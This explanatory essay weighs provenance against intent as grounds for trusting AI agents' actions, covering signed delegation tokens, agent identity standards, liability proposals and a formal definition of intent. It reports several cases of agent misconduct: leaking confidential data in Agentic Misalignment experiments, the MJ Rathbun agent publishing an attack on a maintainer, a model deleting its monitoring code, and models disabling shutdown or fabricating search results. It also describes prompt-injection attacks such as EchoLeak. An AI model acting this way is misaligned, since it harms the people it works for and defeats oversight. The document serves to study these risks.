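# Provenance and Intent as Grounds for Trusting an AI Agent's Actions

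## Two questions to ask about an AI agent's action

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending email, making payments or deleting files. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Agents often act without a human approving each step, so their principals, and strangers affected by their actions, need a way to decide which actions to trust. One basis for trust is provenance, the record of where an action came from: which agent acted, which model it ran on, whose authority it had and what inputs it had read. Another is intent, which is roughly what the action was for.

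Suppose a sales manager uses an agent to handle her correspondence, and the agent emails a confidential price list to an address outside the company. The company's log records the time, the agent's identifier, the manager's account, the recipient, the name of the attachment and a valid permission to send mail. This entry is consistent with at least four explanations for the email.

### Four explanations of one email

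The simplest explanation is that the manager asked the agent to send the price list. She may have had the right to, if the recipient was a customer under a confidentiality agreement, or she may have been taking the list to her next employer. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "harmful compliance" for the second case, where an agent follows a request that is itself harmful.

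An outsider may also have asked for the action through something the agent read. Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads that the agent then treats as an instruction. For example, a supplier's PDF might have had a line of invisible type at the bottom with an order to forward the latest price list. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses EchoLeak, a real vulnerability of this kind in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant. An email with hidden instructions could get the underlying model to reveal private data without the user clicking on anything. Researchers found the vulnerability and Microsoft fixed it, but attackers have adopted the technique. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails aimed at human readers and AI assistants at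 the same time.

A third possibility is that the agent was pursuing a goal it had picked up in training rather than one the company gave it. The evidence comes from simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments Anthropic published in 2025, all 16 models leaked confidential blueprints to a supposed rival firm, at rates from 4% to 100%. But the experimenters had written the goal, serving American interests, into the prompt. When they removed the conflict over goals and any threat to replace the model, one model leaked once in a hundred runs and the others never did. The experiment is therefore mostly evidence of how models act on goals that people give them. Lynch and colleagues tested the possibility more directly with a fictional AI company that was publishing a misleading safety result. No character in the story suggested going outside the company. Of 13 models, one sent confidential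 material out in 3 of 20 runs, six did so in 1 of 20, and six never did. The researchers had looked for scenarios that produce failures, so these figures don't estimate how often leaks would happen in an ordinary office.

Finally, the agent may have made an honest mistake. Ezell and colleagues sort such errors by whether they occur in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. In the example, the agent might have overlooked the word "confidential" on the first page, or taken "send it to the auditors" to mean the wrong firm. It might have chosen email when a secure link was available, or filled in the wrong address. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a minor real case in which a coding assistant on a routine code review could not find its configuration file, collected all the variables on the computer instead, and leaked live passwords.

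These explanations can overlap. Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as a chain of causes, and a successful injection needs both a hostile document and an agent whose filters missed it. It still matters which cause contributed most, because the remedies have little in common. If the manager was stealing, the company has a personnel problem. If a stranger planted text, the company should look for other documents from the same source. If the goal came from training, every copy of the model is suspect. If the address was wrong, the company needs a better address book. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes how people may blame the user's instruction when untrusted data was decisive, if the trace of the incident contains only the final action. In the example, the company could dismiss the manager for something a stranger did.

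### What provenance consists of

A log entry like the one above provides only limited provenance. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) sets a more demanding standard. A proper record should distinguish the authority and facts that governed an action from documents the agent merely retrieved. It should tie each obligation to evidence that someone can check independently, so that the agent's own report of having finished does not count as proof. It should also show which earlier decisions rested on a rule or fact that has since changed. The distinction between governing and retrieved documents matters because an agent can choose the expected action while relying on a draft or an expired waiver. In one test on a purpose-built set of documents, two designs picked the expected action every time but differed in whether they cited records that had no authority.

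The machinery for keeping such records rests on a few basic ideas.

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file or other data. The same file always yields the same hash, changing one comma yields a completely different one, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. If the log includes the attachment's hash, the company can check later whether the price list on its server is exactly the file that was sent, but the hash does not identify who sent it.

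A digital signature supplies that link. The signer holds a pair of keys, one private and one public. A program uses the private key and the hash of a message to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message. The signature establishes who vouched for the message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the message is true.

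An access token is a credential made of signed data, which an agent presents to a service such as the mail server to prove an identity or a permission. The token sets out what the agent may do there and for how long. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) explains that an ordinary "bearer" token works for whoever holds it. Stronger designs require a fresh signature with every request, so a thief who copies the token cannot use it. Some tokens also name the user and the agent in separate fields. But in a survey the paper cites, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having identities of their own, and 45.6% used shared keys for them. With a shared key, the company in the example might not even know which of its agents had sent the file.

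A log is a record of events in the order they happened. To make tampering evident, each entry can include the hash of the previous entry, so that editing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. A log's usefulness depends on what it records. For Ezell and colleagues, an agent's full activity log covers the prompts, outside material such as web pages, the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts) and the outputs, while separate records cover the surrounding software.

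A log like that would help separate the four explanations. The manager's prompt would show whether she had asked, and the documents in the agent's input would contain any planted text. The chain of thought might reveal a misreading or an unexpected goal, though Ezell and colleagues warn that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. Outsiders seldom see any of this. The public advisories on EchoLeak describe what happened but omit the material that would explain why Copilot complied. The model may have failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's requests, or recognised them and obeyed anyway.

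Otsuka and colleagues argue that provenance can prove where an agent came from and how its makers built it, but not why the agent acts as it does.

### Three things people call intent

Part of the trouble with "why" is that writers on agents use the word "intent" for at least three different things.

The principal's intent is what the person who gave the instruction wanted. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) distinguish it from rule-following by asking both whether an action would follow the rules and whether it would do what the user wanted. A system can predict whether a payment will stay under budget and confirm afterwards that it did. It can also estimate beforehand what the user wants, but they argue that it can never confirm the estimate, because the answer is in the user's head. Asking her later does not fully solve this, since people judge an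 instruction differently once they know how things turned out. Their argument seems right for a loose instruction such as "deal with the auditors", but too strict for "send this file to Priya", where most people would accept the user's word about what she wanted.

The agent's own intent, or aim, is the outcome its action was chosen to bring about. The word need not imply an inner life. Ezell and colleagues likewise offer their "cognitive errors" as a tool of analysis, not as a claim that agents have human-like minds. To work out why a model acted as it did, Lynch and colleagues look at what it appeared to believe, what alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning and how its behaviour changed in similar runs.

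The law has a third notion, mens rea, which is the mental state an offence requires, such as purpose or recklessness. Courts developed it for people, and whether it can apply to an AI agent is disputed.

The three come apart in the example.

| Explanation | Principal's intent | Agent's aim | Whose mens rea a court might examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager asked for it | To send the file | To do as she asked | The manager's, if the disclosure was unlawful |
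| Planted text hijacked the agent | Not to send it | To carry out the planted instruction | The attacker's |
| The agent pursued a goal from training | Not to send it | An outcome nobody at the company chose | Unclear, since no person wanted the disclosure |
| The agent made a mistake | To send something else, or to someone else | To do what the manager wanted | Perhaps that of whoever set the agent up, if they were reckless |

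An agent that makes a mistake and an agent that faithfully runs an errand have the same aim, so asking about aims would clear both, even though the mistake lost the company its price list for nothing. The hijacked agent is harder to classify than the table suggests, because one could equally say that it was still trying to be helpful but had lost track of whose instructions counted.

### Trust before the act and after it

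Trust also covers two decisions. Before the email goes out, a person or a system must decide whether to allow it. Afterwards, someone must decide who is responsible for it.

Deciding beforehand whether to allow an action is usually fast and automatic. Otsuka and colleagues describe checkpoints that intercept each proposed action and block it if it violates a policy. Bhatia and Neuman place the check just before what database engineers call the commit point, the moment after which a system can no longer simply abort. The checkpoint has little to go on beyond the token, the policy and the proposed email. Blocking an action can also harm the user. Bhatia and Neuman imagine an agent that has already paid a holding deposit on a flat when a letting agency's agent demands the user's full bank history. The security monitor correctly stops everything, and the user loses the deposit.

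The later decision allows more time and possibly more evidence, but the recipient has already read the price list, and no protocol can undo that. The evidence also depends on what people chose to keep before anything went wrong. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default.

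An outsider harmed by an agent may not even be able to find out who is behind it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of a badly configured price-monitoring agent that floods another firm's service with requests. The affected firm can see the traffic but cannot connect it to the account behind the agent. Although the agent's operator meant no harm, the firm still needs to know whom to contact.

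### Trusting intentions and relying on behaviour

In *AI and Trust*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2023) draws a distinction close to the one between intent and provenance. People trust a friend's intentions and expect good actions to follow from them, which Schneier calls interpersonal trust. They may not know whether a stranger wants to steal, but they can be fairly confident that he won't, because laws and security technologies constrain him. Schneier calls this social trust, and it is about reliability and predictability. Someone can ask a friend to carry a parcel across town or pay the post office to do it, but only social trust can scale to a global delivery network.

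He worries that people will confuse the two when they deal with AI. People are inclined to trust an assistant that talks like a person the way they trust friends, but it is a service that a company runs, possibly in the company's own interest. Schneier's *AI and Trust* (2025), a later version of the essay, keeps the contrast and adds that people must also be able to rule out that somebody has hacked the system.

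Provenance belongs fairly clearly with social trust, since it serves an agent as a badge and tracking number serve a courier. Asking about an agent's aim looks more like how people trust a friend, but the fit is loose. Schneier himself wants AI whose goals people understand, and an engineer can study a system's aims simply to predict what it will do. People can also judge an agent reliable from a long record of good performance, which establishes neither its origin nor its aims.

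People have taken three positions on these questions. The provenance position is that every agent should have a verifiable identity and leave a signed, traceable record of what it does. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that responsibility for agents cannot work in practice without such records. The intent position is that people should judge an agent by what it was trying to achieve, however good its credentials are. The legal position is that the law should hold the people and companies behind an agent to objective standards of conduct, though some lawyers want courts to attribute intent to the machine itself instead.

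## The case for provenance: identify the agent and sign what it does

The argument for provenance starts from the position of an outsider, such as a bank, a website or a private person, who has to deal with somebody else's agent. The outsider usually cannot read the agent's prompt or chain of thought, and might not be able to interpret them anyway. Checking a signature is much easier, since ordinary software can do it in a fraction of a second, and the result is the same whether the agent really has goals or only behaves as if it did. If the signature leads back to a person or a company, the outsider also has someone to complain to, bill or sue. Supporters of this view can accept that agents have aims and that aims matter, but they would still rather base trust on something an outsider can check.

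### An agent without a known owner

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun offered the project a small performance improvement. As Willison (2026) noted at the time, the code was clearly AI-generated, and it responded to an issue labelled as a good first task. Shambaugh closed the pull request. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he explains that matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, and that he had written up this issue so that beginners would have something to learn on.

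The agent, called MJ Rathbun, then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh. According to his first account, copied in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent had gone through his past contributions, looked up personal information about him, and argued that ego and fear of competition drove his decision. It also invented some details. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw supported the agent.

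Nobody knew whose agent it was. Shambaugh considered two explanations. Someone might have told the agent to write the post, or told it in advance to retaliate against people who crossed it. Alternatively, the behaviour might have grown out of its "soul document", a file that sets the personality of agents built on the OpenClaw software and can be rewritten by the agent as it runs. He thought the distinction mattered less than many commenters did, because either someone had found an untraceable tool for harassment or a program had attacked a person who stood in its way. He wanted a way to identify agents and trace their owners, liability for operators, and a duty on platforms to enforce the rules.

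Shambaugh found that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack was posted eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The pattern does suggest that nobody was typing the commands one by one, since a person would have needed to sleep. But the operator could still have given a single instruction in the seventh hour, and Shambaugh left open whether the operator had directed the attack.

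In mid-February the operator came forward anonymously and described the project as a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. The statement, in Longterm Wiki's copy of Shambaugh's fourth post, describes very light supervision, with replies to the agent such as "you respond, dont ask me". The agent ran on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything the agent was doing. The agent kept running for six days after the attack.

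So there was still no named person to hold to account, only an anonymous statement about what had happened. Shambaugh had set a sensible test for anyone who claimed to own the agent. They were to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts, which would prove they controlled the account without revealing their name. Formal schemes for agent identity use much the same idea. If GitHub had required every agent's account to carry a credential linked to a verified person, it could have contacted the operator on the first day. The credential would not have stopped the agent from writing the post or shown whether someone had told it to.

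### What an agent's identity refers to

The issuer of such a credential must first decide what it identifies. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four levels of identity, and the Rathbun case shows why people should not treat them as the same.

| Level | What it picks out | Typical evidence | MJ Rathbun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights and architecture | A hash of the weights, a model card | Several models from several companies |
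| Configured agent | The system prompt, persona and tools | A hash of the system prompt | A persona whose defining file the agent could edit |
| Running process | One execution on one machine | A short-lived certificate | OpenClaw on a virtual machine |
| Delegated authority | What a person or organisation has allowed | A token that leads back to them | Nothing an outsider could check |

Two firms that run the same weights have the same model, even if they set it up differently. Developers usually document a model with a model card, which describes its training data, intended use and test results. The card is only a disclosure, so it gives an outsider no proof that the model answering today is the one described. Establishing how the model came to behave as it does is harder still.

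Otsuka and colleagues find most of the weaknesses at the level of the configured agent, because an attacker can inject a prompt, steal a credential or abuse a tool without touching the model. The technology is most mature at the level of the running process. The SPIFFE system checks a process and issues it a short-lived certificate, which lets a company tell apart thousands of processes with the same configuration. The certificate proves that the company is communicating with a trusted process, but it doesn't guarantee what that process will do next.

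In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan (2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session with a particular model, an identifier that lets the people dealing with that instance look up information about it. Chan compares this to an aircraft identifier, which picks out one Boeing 747 and also helps people learn about others of the same class. Chan thinks the case for identifiers is strongest where an AI system could have a large effect, for instance by moving money or contacting real people. Rathbun's post about Shambaugh seems to be such a case.

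Tracing actions only as far as an instance identifier would still have been of little use in that case, because the models changed, the persona file could change, and the operator could have started a new process at any time. Only the operator was likely to stay the same, which is why so much work on provenance concentrates on delegated authority.

### Two names in the token

Many agents now impersonate their users. They log in with the user's account or click through websites in the user's browser, so the service records their actions as the user's own. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) is a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops a common standard for logging in to websites. It argues for replacing impersonation with explicit delegation, in which the agent acts "on behalf of" a user. The access token then has one field for the user who granted the authority, usually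 labelled "sub" for subject, and another for the agent using it, such as "act" for actor.

In the earlier price list example, if the agent impersonated the manager, the log would contain only her name, and she would have some trouble showing that she hadn't sent the email herself. If the log names both her and the agent, the company can see that the agent sent the email under her authority. It can also suspend the agent without locking her out of her mailbox, or apply stricter limits to agents than to staff. The company still couldn't tell from the log whether she had asked for this particular email.

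*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes how an ordinary user might grant such authority. The method builds on OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets someone give a calendar app permission to read their airline bookings without giving it their airline password. The user first logs in with an identity provider, a service that confirms who people are. She then registers the agent with the same provider, which can happen in the background when she creates the agent. Finally, she signs a delegation token that authorises the agent to act for her.

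The scheme uses three tokens. The first describes the user, as in an everyday login. The second describes the agent and can include its capabilities and known limitations. The third, the delegation token, refers to the other two, for example by including their hashes, so that nobody can transfer the permission to a different agent. It also has limits and an expiry date. A website that receives the tokens can confirm that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person allowed the kind of action it is attempting.

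A credential's description of an agent may be as useful as the agent's name. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose text-only agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it a patient's full record, including a video assessment that the agent cannot process. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the credential had listed the limitation, the portal could have asked for a person to watch the video. Nobody has bad intentions here, and knowing the agent's aim wouldn't help much.

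Deciding what a permission should say is also difficult. South and colleagues separate limits on tasks ("draft a financial report") from limits on resources ("read this folder but change nothing in it"). They recommend resource limits as the foundation because conventional software can enforce them exactly, even when the model has been tricked. Users would rather write in plain language, so an AI system could translate their wishes into formal rules for them to review and correct. South and colleagues leave the reliability of that translation to future work. They also warn that people who face too many approval requests start granting them without reading, and the same habit would presumably weaken users' review of the translated rules.

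### Who speaks for whom

Agents also delegate to other agents, and then a service at the far end has to work out whether a request really carries the authority of a person it has never met. Butler Lampson, Martín Abadi, Michael Burrows and Edward Wobber set out the logic for computer networks in *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (1992), long before anyone had AI agents to worry about. Their central rule is:

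*If A speaks for B, and A says s, then B says s.*

In this logic, A and B can be people, programs or cryptographic keys, and "says" covers any statement that a system can attribute to one of them, such as a signed message. If a key speaks for the manager and signs an order, the system treats the order as hers. Under a second rule, B can delegate authority to A by saying that A speaks for B. Applying these two rules repeatedly produces chains of delegation.

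The plain rule delegates everything B could say, which is far too much authority for an agent with a company card, so in practice each grant must have limits. Attenuation is the rule that each step of delegation may narrow permissions but never widen them.

Suppose the manager lets her assistant agent make travel payments of up to $500 each. The assistant authorises a planning agent to make hotel payments of up to $300, and the planning agent authorises a booking agent to pay one hotel up to $200. The booking agent then asks the hotel to charge $180. The hotel's payment service receives the whole chain of authorisations and checks each one in order, starting with the manager's.

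| Signed statement | Signer | What the payment service checks |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant may make travel payments of up to $500 for me | Manager | The signature fits the manager's public key, the company vouches for that key, and the grant is still in force |
| The planner may make hotel payments of up to $300 for me | Assistant | The signature fits the key in the manager's grant, hotels count as travel, and $300 is no more than $500 |
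| The booker may pay this hotel up to $200 for me | Planner | The signature fits the key in the assistant's grant, this is a hotel, and $200 is no more than $300 |
| Charge $180 for this room | Booker | The signature fits the key in the planner's grant, the payee is right, $180 is no more than $200, and the request is new |

The booker says "charge $180", and it speaks for the planner on payments of up to $200 to this hotel, so the planner says it too. By the same reasoning, so does the assistant, and then the manager. The payment service can therefore treat the charge as the manager's, although she has never heard of the booker.

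If the planner had instead granted the booker $1,000, the service should reject the grant, because the planner had only $300 to give. A more lenient system might accept the chain and apply the lowest limit in it, $300. In both designs, a faulty or dishonest agent in the middle cannot create authority that the manager never gave. This works only if the service checks the whole chain, because the last token alone would have a valid signature and a limit of $1,000.

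The booker's signature on the final request matters as much as the grants. It covers the amount, the recipient and a number that the booker uses only once, so nobody can later change $180 to $1,800 or submit the same request again. Neither the signature nor the grants show that the log of requests is complete or that the manager would have wanted this hotel. Here, "the manager says" means only that the charge falls within her authority.

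The limits in the example apply to single payments, so the booker could make ten charges of $180 and each would pass. To limit total spending, something has to track the total. South describes two ways of arranging delegation. In the centralised approach, an agent asks an authorisation server for a narrower token each time it wants to delegate. This takes longer, but the server is a natural place to keep a running total and cancel permissions. In the decentralised approach, which uses token formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits, the holder of a token can narrow it and pass it on without contacting anyone. This suits fast-moving groups of agents, but if the manager cancels the assistant's authority, there is no clear way to tell every service that might still accept the booker's token.

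South calls revocation a largely unsolved problem. Some standards for sending cancellation notices between organisations are in development. Issuers can also limit a token to a fixed number of operations so that a late cancellation does less damage, but this again requires somebody to count the operations.

### Responsibility follows the key

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes the fullest legal argument along these lines. It opens with a homeowner in 2030 who lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent creates seventeen copies of itself, consults models from other companies and sends out cheap open-source agents to probe nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody will claim the agent that approved the connection. Arbel and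 colleagues ask how many AI actors the story contains, and doubt that psychology or metaphysics will give a court an answer in time.

Their solution is a new legal entity, the "Algorithmic Corporation" or A-corp, which AI systems would run and identifiable humans would own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. When someone sets up an A-corp, an AI system would receive a master private key and could issue tokens with narrower permissions to others. In the network example, one copy might have a token to inspect settings but not change them, while another could authorise purchases of up to $100. A bank would check each signature against a public registry and see whether the action was within the token's limits. After an incident, investigators would trace the token to the master key, then to the A-corp and its human owners.

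The bank does not need to know whether two copies are "the same" agent. Arbel and colleagues compare this with the office chat service Slack, which checks that a user's login is valid but not whether she is psychologically continuous with the person who logged in yesterday. Responsibility depends on who holds the key and on the record of delegation.

The rule is stricter than the one for human staff. A company can sometimes argue that an employee acted outside the job. An A-corp could not make that argument about an AI system using its credentials, since the law would recognise no separate agent to blame. This makes attribution easy and gives owners a reason to protect their keys, but an owner could also be liable for what a thief or a hijacked agent did with a valid key.

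Finding the owner does not guarantee compensation either. Arbel and colleagues would give owners limited liability, so they could generally lose only what they had put into the A-corp. Courts could hold an owner liable for more if the owner had committed fraud, mixed personal and company money, or left the A-corp with too little capital. Still, a victim might trace an action through valid signatures to an A-corp with almost no money. Arbel and colleagues are open to greater liability if experience shows it is needed.

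They call linking actions to humans "thin" identity and consider it necessary but insufficient. Owners may be abroad or insolvent, and even a careful owner can't foresee everything an agent will do. They therefore want the law to give AI agents incentives of their own. That requires "thick" identity, which divides the mass of models and copies into lasting units with coherent goals. They expect A-corps to bring this about through self-interest. AI systems controlling an A-corp's money would share their keys only with systems that had similar goals, and A-corps that chose badly would go bankrupt. Their comparison with ordinary companies makes this plausible, but it is a prediction about an institution that does not yet exist. The simpler part of the proposal, in which a signature leads to an owner, does not depend on that prediction.

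### From proposals to standards

Much of this work extends standards that already handle logins for people and apps. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes a common format for an agent's identity, its delegation chain and its attestation, a signed statement that particular software or a particular model is running. South found existing standards adequate when a company's own agents use the company's own tools, but inadequate when an agent deals with another organisation or passes work to other agents.

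For the open web, South describes Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. An agent would attach a signature to each request it makes to a website, so the site could recognise the agent from any network address. The signature identifies the platform that runs the agent, not the individual user, and the platform has to answer for its customers. The web security company Cloudflare was among the firms working on the proposal in 2025.

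As of April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues could find no standard that covered the whole life of an agent's identity. OAuth handled a single step of delegation well but had no way to link several steps, so the hotel in the example above could not have relied on it alone. AIMS, an IETF draft, combined existing standards into a broader design, but it was an individual submission and important parts of its security section were still unwritten. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had published a concept paper with five areas of focus but no guidance on implementation. Meanwhile, vendors were selling agent identity products that used incompatible credentials.

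Singapore published a governance framework for agents in January 2026, following security guidance that treats identity spoofing as a threat. Otsuka and colleagues list China's rules on labelling AI-generated content and its draft rules on virtual humans, which would prohibit bypassing authentication. The United States started an initiative on agent standards in February but had no federal law on AI identity. According to their survey, no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents. A signature might therefore lead to a person whose liability was unclear.

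A narrower proposal from science suggests what a finished scheme could look like. *AICID* (2026) describes a permanent identifier for AI systems that write research papers. To register a system, its operator would have to log in with an ORCID, the identifier human researchers already use. If a paper turned out to contain fabricated data, the linked ORCID would lead to the person responsible.

A journal can insist on such an identifier because it decides what to publish. Elsewhere, the people who most need to be identified have little reason to adopt one voluntarily. Arbel and colleagues point out that even well-meaning users of agents risk liability and would, other things equal, prefer that nobody could trace an agent's actions to them. They expect voluntary adoption to fall short and suggest making identification a condition of access to things agents need, such as American markets or computing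 power. Code-hosting sites could set similar conditions on a smaller scale. Such rules are harder to enforce against an agent that operates a browser just as its user would, because the site's operators may not realise they should ask for a credential.

### The cost to privacy

A scheme that would have let people trace Rathbun's operator could also let them track everyone else's agents. If an agent presents the same identifier everywhere when it books medical appointments, compares loans and reads political news, it leaves a detailed picture of its user. South acknowledges that the traceability an audit needs also makes such profiles possible.

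The technical response is to have users and agents reveal less. South and colleagues suggest separate credentials for work and private life. They also discuss "verifiable credentials", which are signed documents from which a user or agent can disclose only the parts a service needs. In some designs, a service can check these credentials without contacting a central login provider each time, so no single company has to learn which services the agent has used. A zero-knowledge proof, a more advanced cryptographic method, lets an agent prove that it is allowed to view certain medical data without revealing who it is. Ordinary login systems already have well-tested ways to renew and cancel permissions, and developers would have to rebuild much of that for these more private alternatives.

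Cryptography cannot remove the conflict entirely, because if nobody can ever find the operator, Shambaugh is no better off. Car number plates suggest a reasonable compromise. Anyone who witnesses an accident can write down the number, but only certain authorities can look up the owner. An agent could likewise show the public a pseudonym while an identity provider held the operator's name and released it under legal process. Arbel and colleagues go further and want public disclosure of who owns each A-corp. That seems appropriate for a business that borrows money or signs contracts, but rather excessive for an agent that helps one person with correspondence.

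The number-plate arrangement depends on who controls the lookup. A government could find its critics through the same procedure that the victim of a defamatory post would use to find its author. Websites may also start to refuse agents without credentials, creating what South calls a two-tiered web, where anonymous agents get restricted access. Supporters of provenance can limit the damage by asking for identification in proportion to what an agent might do. Identification is easier to justify for a bank transfer than for reading a public page.

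### What copying does to identity

The other serious objection is that AI agents cannot have unique identities. Otsuka and colleagues note that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies at once, and Shambaugh described his attacker as something its owner could edit and duplicate without end. Arbel and colleagues add that one can copy the weights alone, the weights and the system prompt, or the whole conversation so far. If two copies then do different things, it is unclear which is the original agent.

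This matters less for holding people responsible than it first appears. If a company runs a thousand copies under credentials traceable to it, the company is responsible for all of them, and a court doesn't need to count them. Copying a model's weights does not by itself give the copy authority to spend money or sign for someone.

But keys are also data. If the key is in an ordinary file, anyone who copies the entire machine gets a second agent that can produce the same signatures. Both agents could then spend up to the limit at different shops, unless the shops consulted a shared record. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce uniqueness without binding an identity to hardware. A chip can hold the private key and sign requests without releasing it, so a copy of the agent on another computer can't sign. Certificates that expire after a few minutes also help. These measures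 establish which machine or process is acting, which is enough to bill the right customer or shut down the right server.

Identifying an agent and signing its actions doesn't help much to deter the agent itself. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always takes the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna has no effect on Betty. If each twin is content as long as either gets her way, punishing only one doesn't work either, and they may cooperate to mislead the court. Whether to treat the twins as one agent or two depends on what they want, which accurate identity papers might not show.

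## The case for intent: judge an agent by what it was trying to bring about

An agent's intent matters even when everyone knows which agent acted, because the same action can have different explanations that call for different remedies. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, imagines an AI company whose model deletes the code that monitors its actions. If the model was confused and only trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it will find a way around the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive protection.

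The same problem arises when the harm depends on several steps. An agent might copy a customer list to a backup folder, create a test account and give that account access to the folder. Each step could be routine and within the agent's permissions, but together they could prepare for a theft. The company can write a rule against this combination only after somebody has thought of it.

Knowing an agent's aims also helps people predict what it will do where no rule or past record applies. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), discusses a model that rarely interferes with its own shutdown. Its training may have reduced its tendency to preserve itself, or only its tendency to interfere with procedures that people have set up. Shutdown tests would give the same result either way, but the model would behave differently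 in the two cases if something that doesn't look like a shutdown threatened it.

Judging agents by their aims doesn't require assuming that a bad act shows a bad aim. The Alignment Forum post lists ten worrying cases that turned out to have benign explanations. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, despite instructions not to. They were confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown, and the behaviour disappeared when researchers told them which took priority. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after testers fed it fake defamatory content about its developer. It had mistaken the content for a prompt injection, which its training had taught it to ignore. Someone who saw only the outputs might have concluded that the maths models were protecting themselves and that Claude was covering up for its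 developer.

Real incidents can be harder to classify. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects such incidents from public sources, describes the boundary between following instructions badly and pursuing a different goal as inherently blurred. As models become more capable, though, incompetence will be a less plausible excuse for some kinds of behaviour.

### Intent without an inner life

Judging an AI agent by its intent makes sense only if it is meaningful to talk about a machine's intentions. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has warned against describing AI systems with words such as "believes" and "intends", because they encourage people to imagine a human mind. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) addresses this concern by defining intent without mentioning consciousness or feelings. Under its definition, an agent intends an outcome if another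 action would have served the agent just as well had that outcome been certain to happen anyway.

Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were sure to grow anyway, she would not want to water them, so she intends their growth. Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, which also destroys Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but he would still have a reason if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends the payment but not the damage to the car, even though he knew it would happen.

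The definition covers means as well as ends. To fetch coffee, a robot may need to get beans, work the machine and stop people from switching it off before it finishes. It intends each of these steps, because it could skip any step that was certain to happen without its help. This matters for safety because a robot with a harmless goal may still intend a harmful step, such as resisting being switched off.

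One objection is that the definition is too broad. A thermostat turns the heating off when the sun warms the room, so in a sense it "intends" a warm room. Ward and colleagues accept that the behaviour-based version of their test may apply to a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. This breadth does little harm when we are deciding whether to trust a machine, because knowing that a thermostat works towards a warm room helps us predict what it will do.

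*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that a system can have intent even if it simply reacts to its situation without planning ahead. It draws on a definition that psychologists have tested on ordinary people, under which someone intended a result if their attitude towards that result caused it. Many agents that learn from rewards estimate how much reward they can expect from each state. The paper suggests using this estimate to test for "disappointment", which would presumably appear as a drop in expected reward when an outcome fails to occur.

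### A recommender in numbers

Ward and colleagues' running example is a recommender, software that chooses what a video service shows its user. The user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and the recommender observes which. It can show comedy, drama or addictive content, and the user watches anything that is addictive or fits their preference. The recommender scores 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise.

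Suppose an agent always shows addictive content. One can find out what it intends by comparing this with the alternative of always showing the wrong genre.

| Policy | User prefers comedy | User prefers drama | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always addictive content | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always the wrong genre | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong genre, but comedy fans are certain to watch anyway | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Wrong genre, but everyone is certain to watch anyway | 1 | 1 | 1 |

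If only comedy fans were certain to watch, the alternative would earn 1/2, still less than the 1 earned by addictive content. If everyone were certain to watch, the alternative would also earn 1, and the recommender would have no reason to prefer addictive content. The recommender therefore intends the user to watch, whichever genre they prefer.

In symbols, the condition is:

*EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y fixed in W)*

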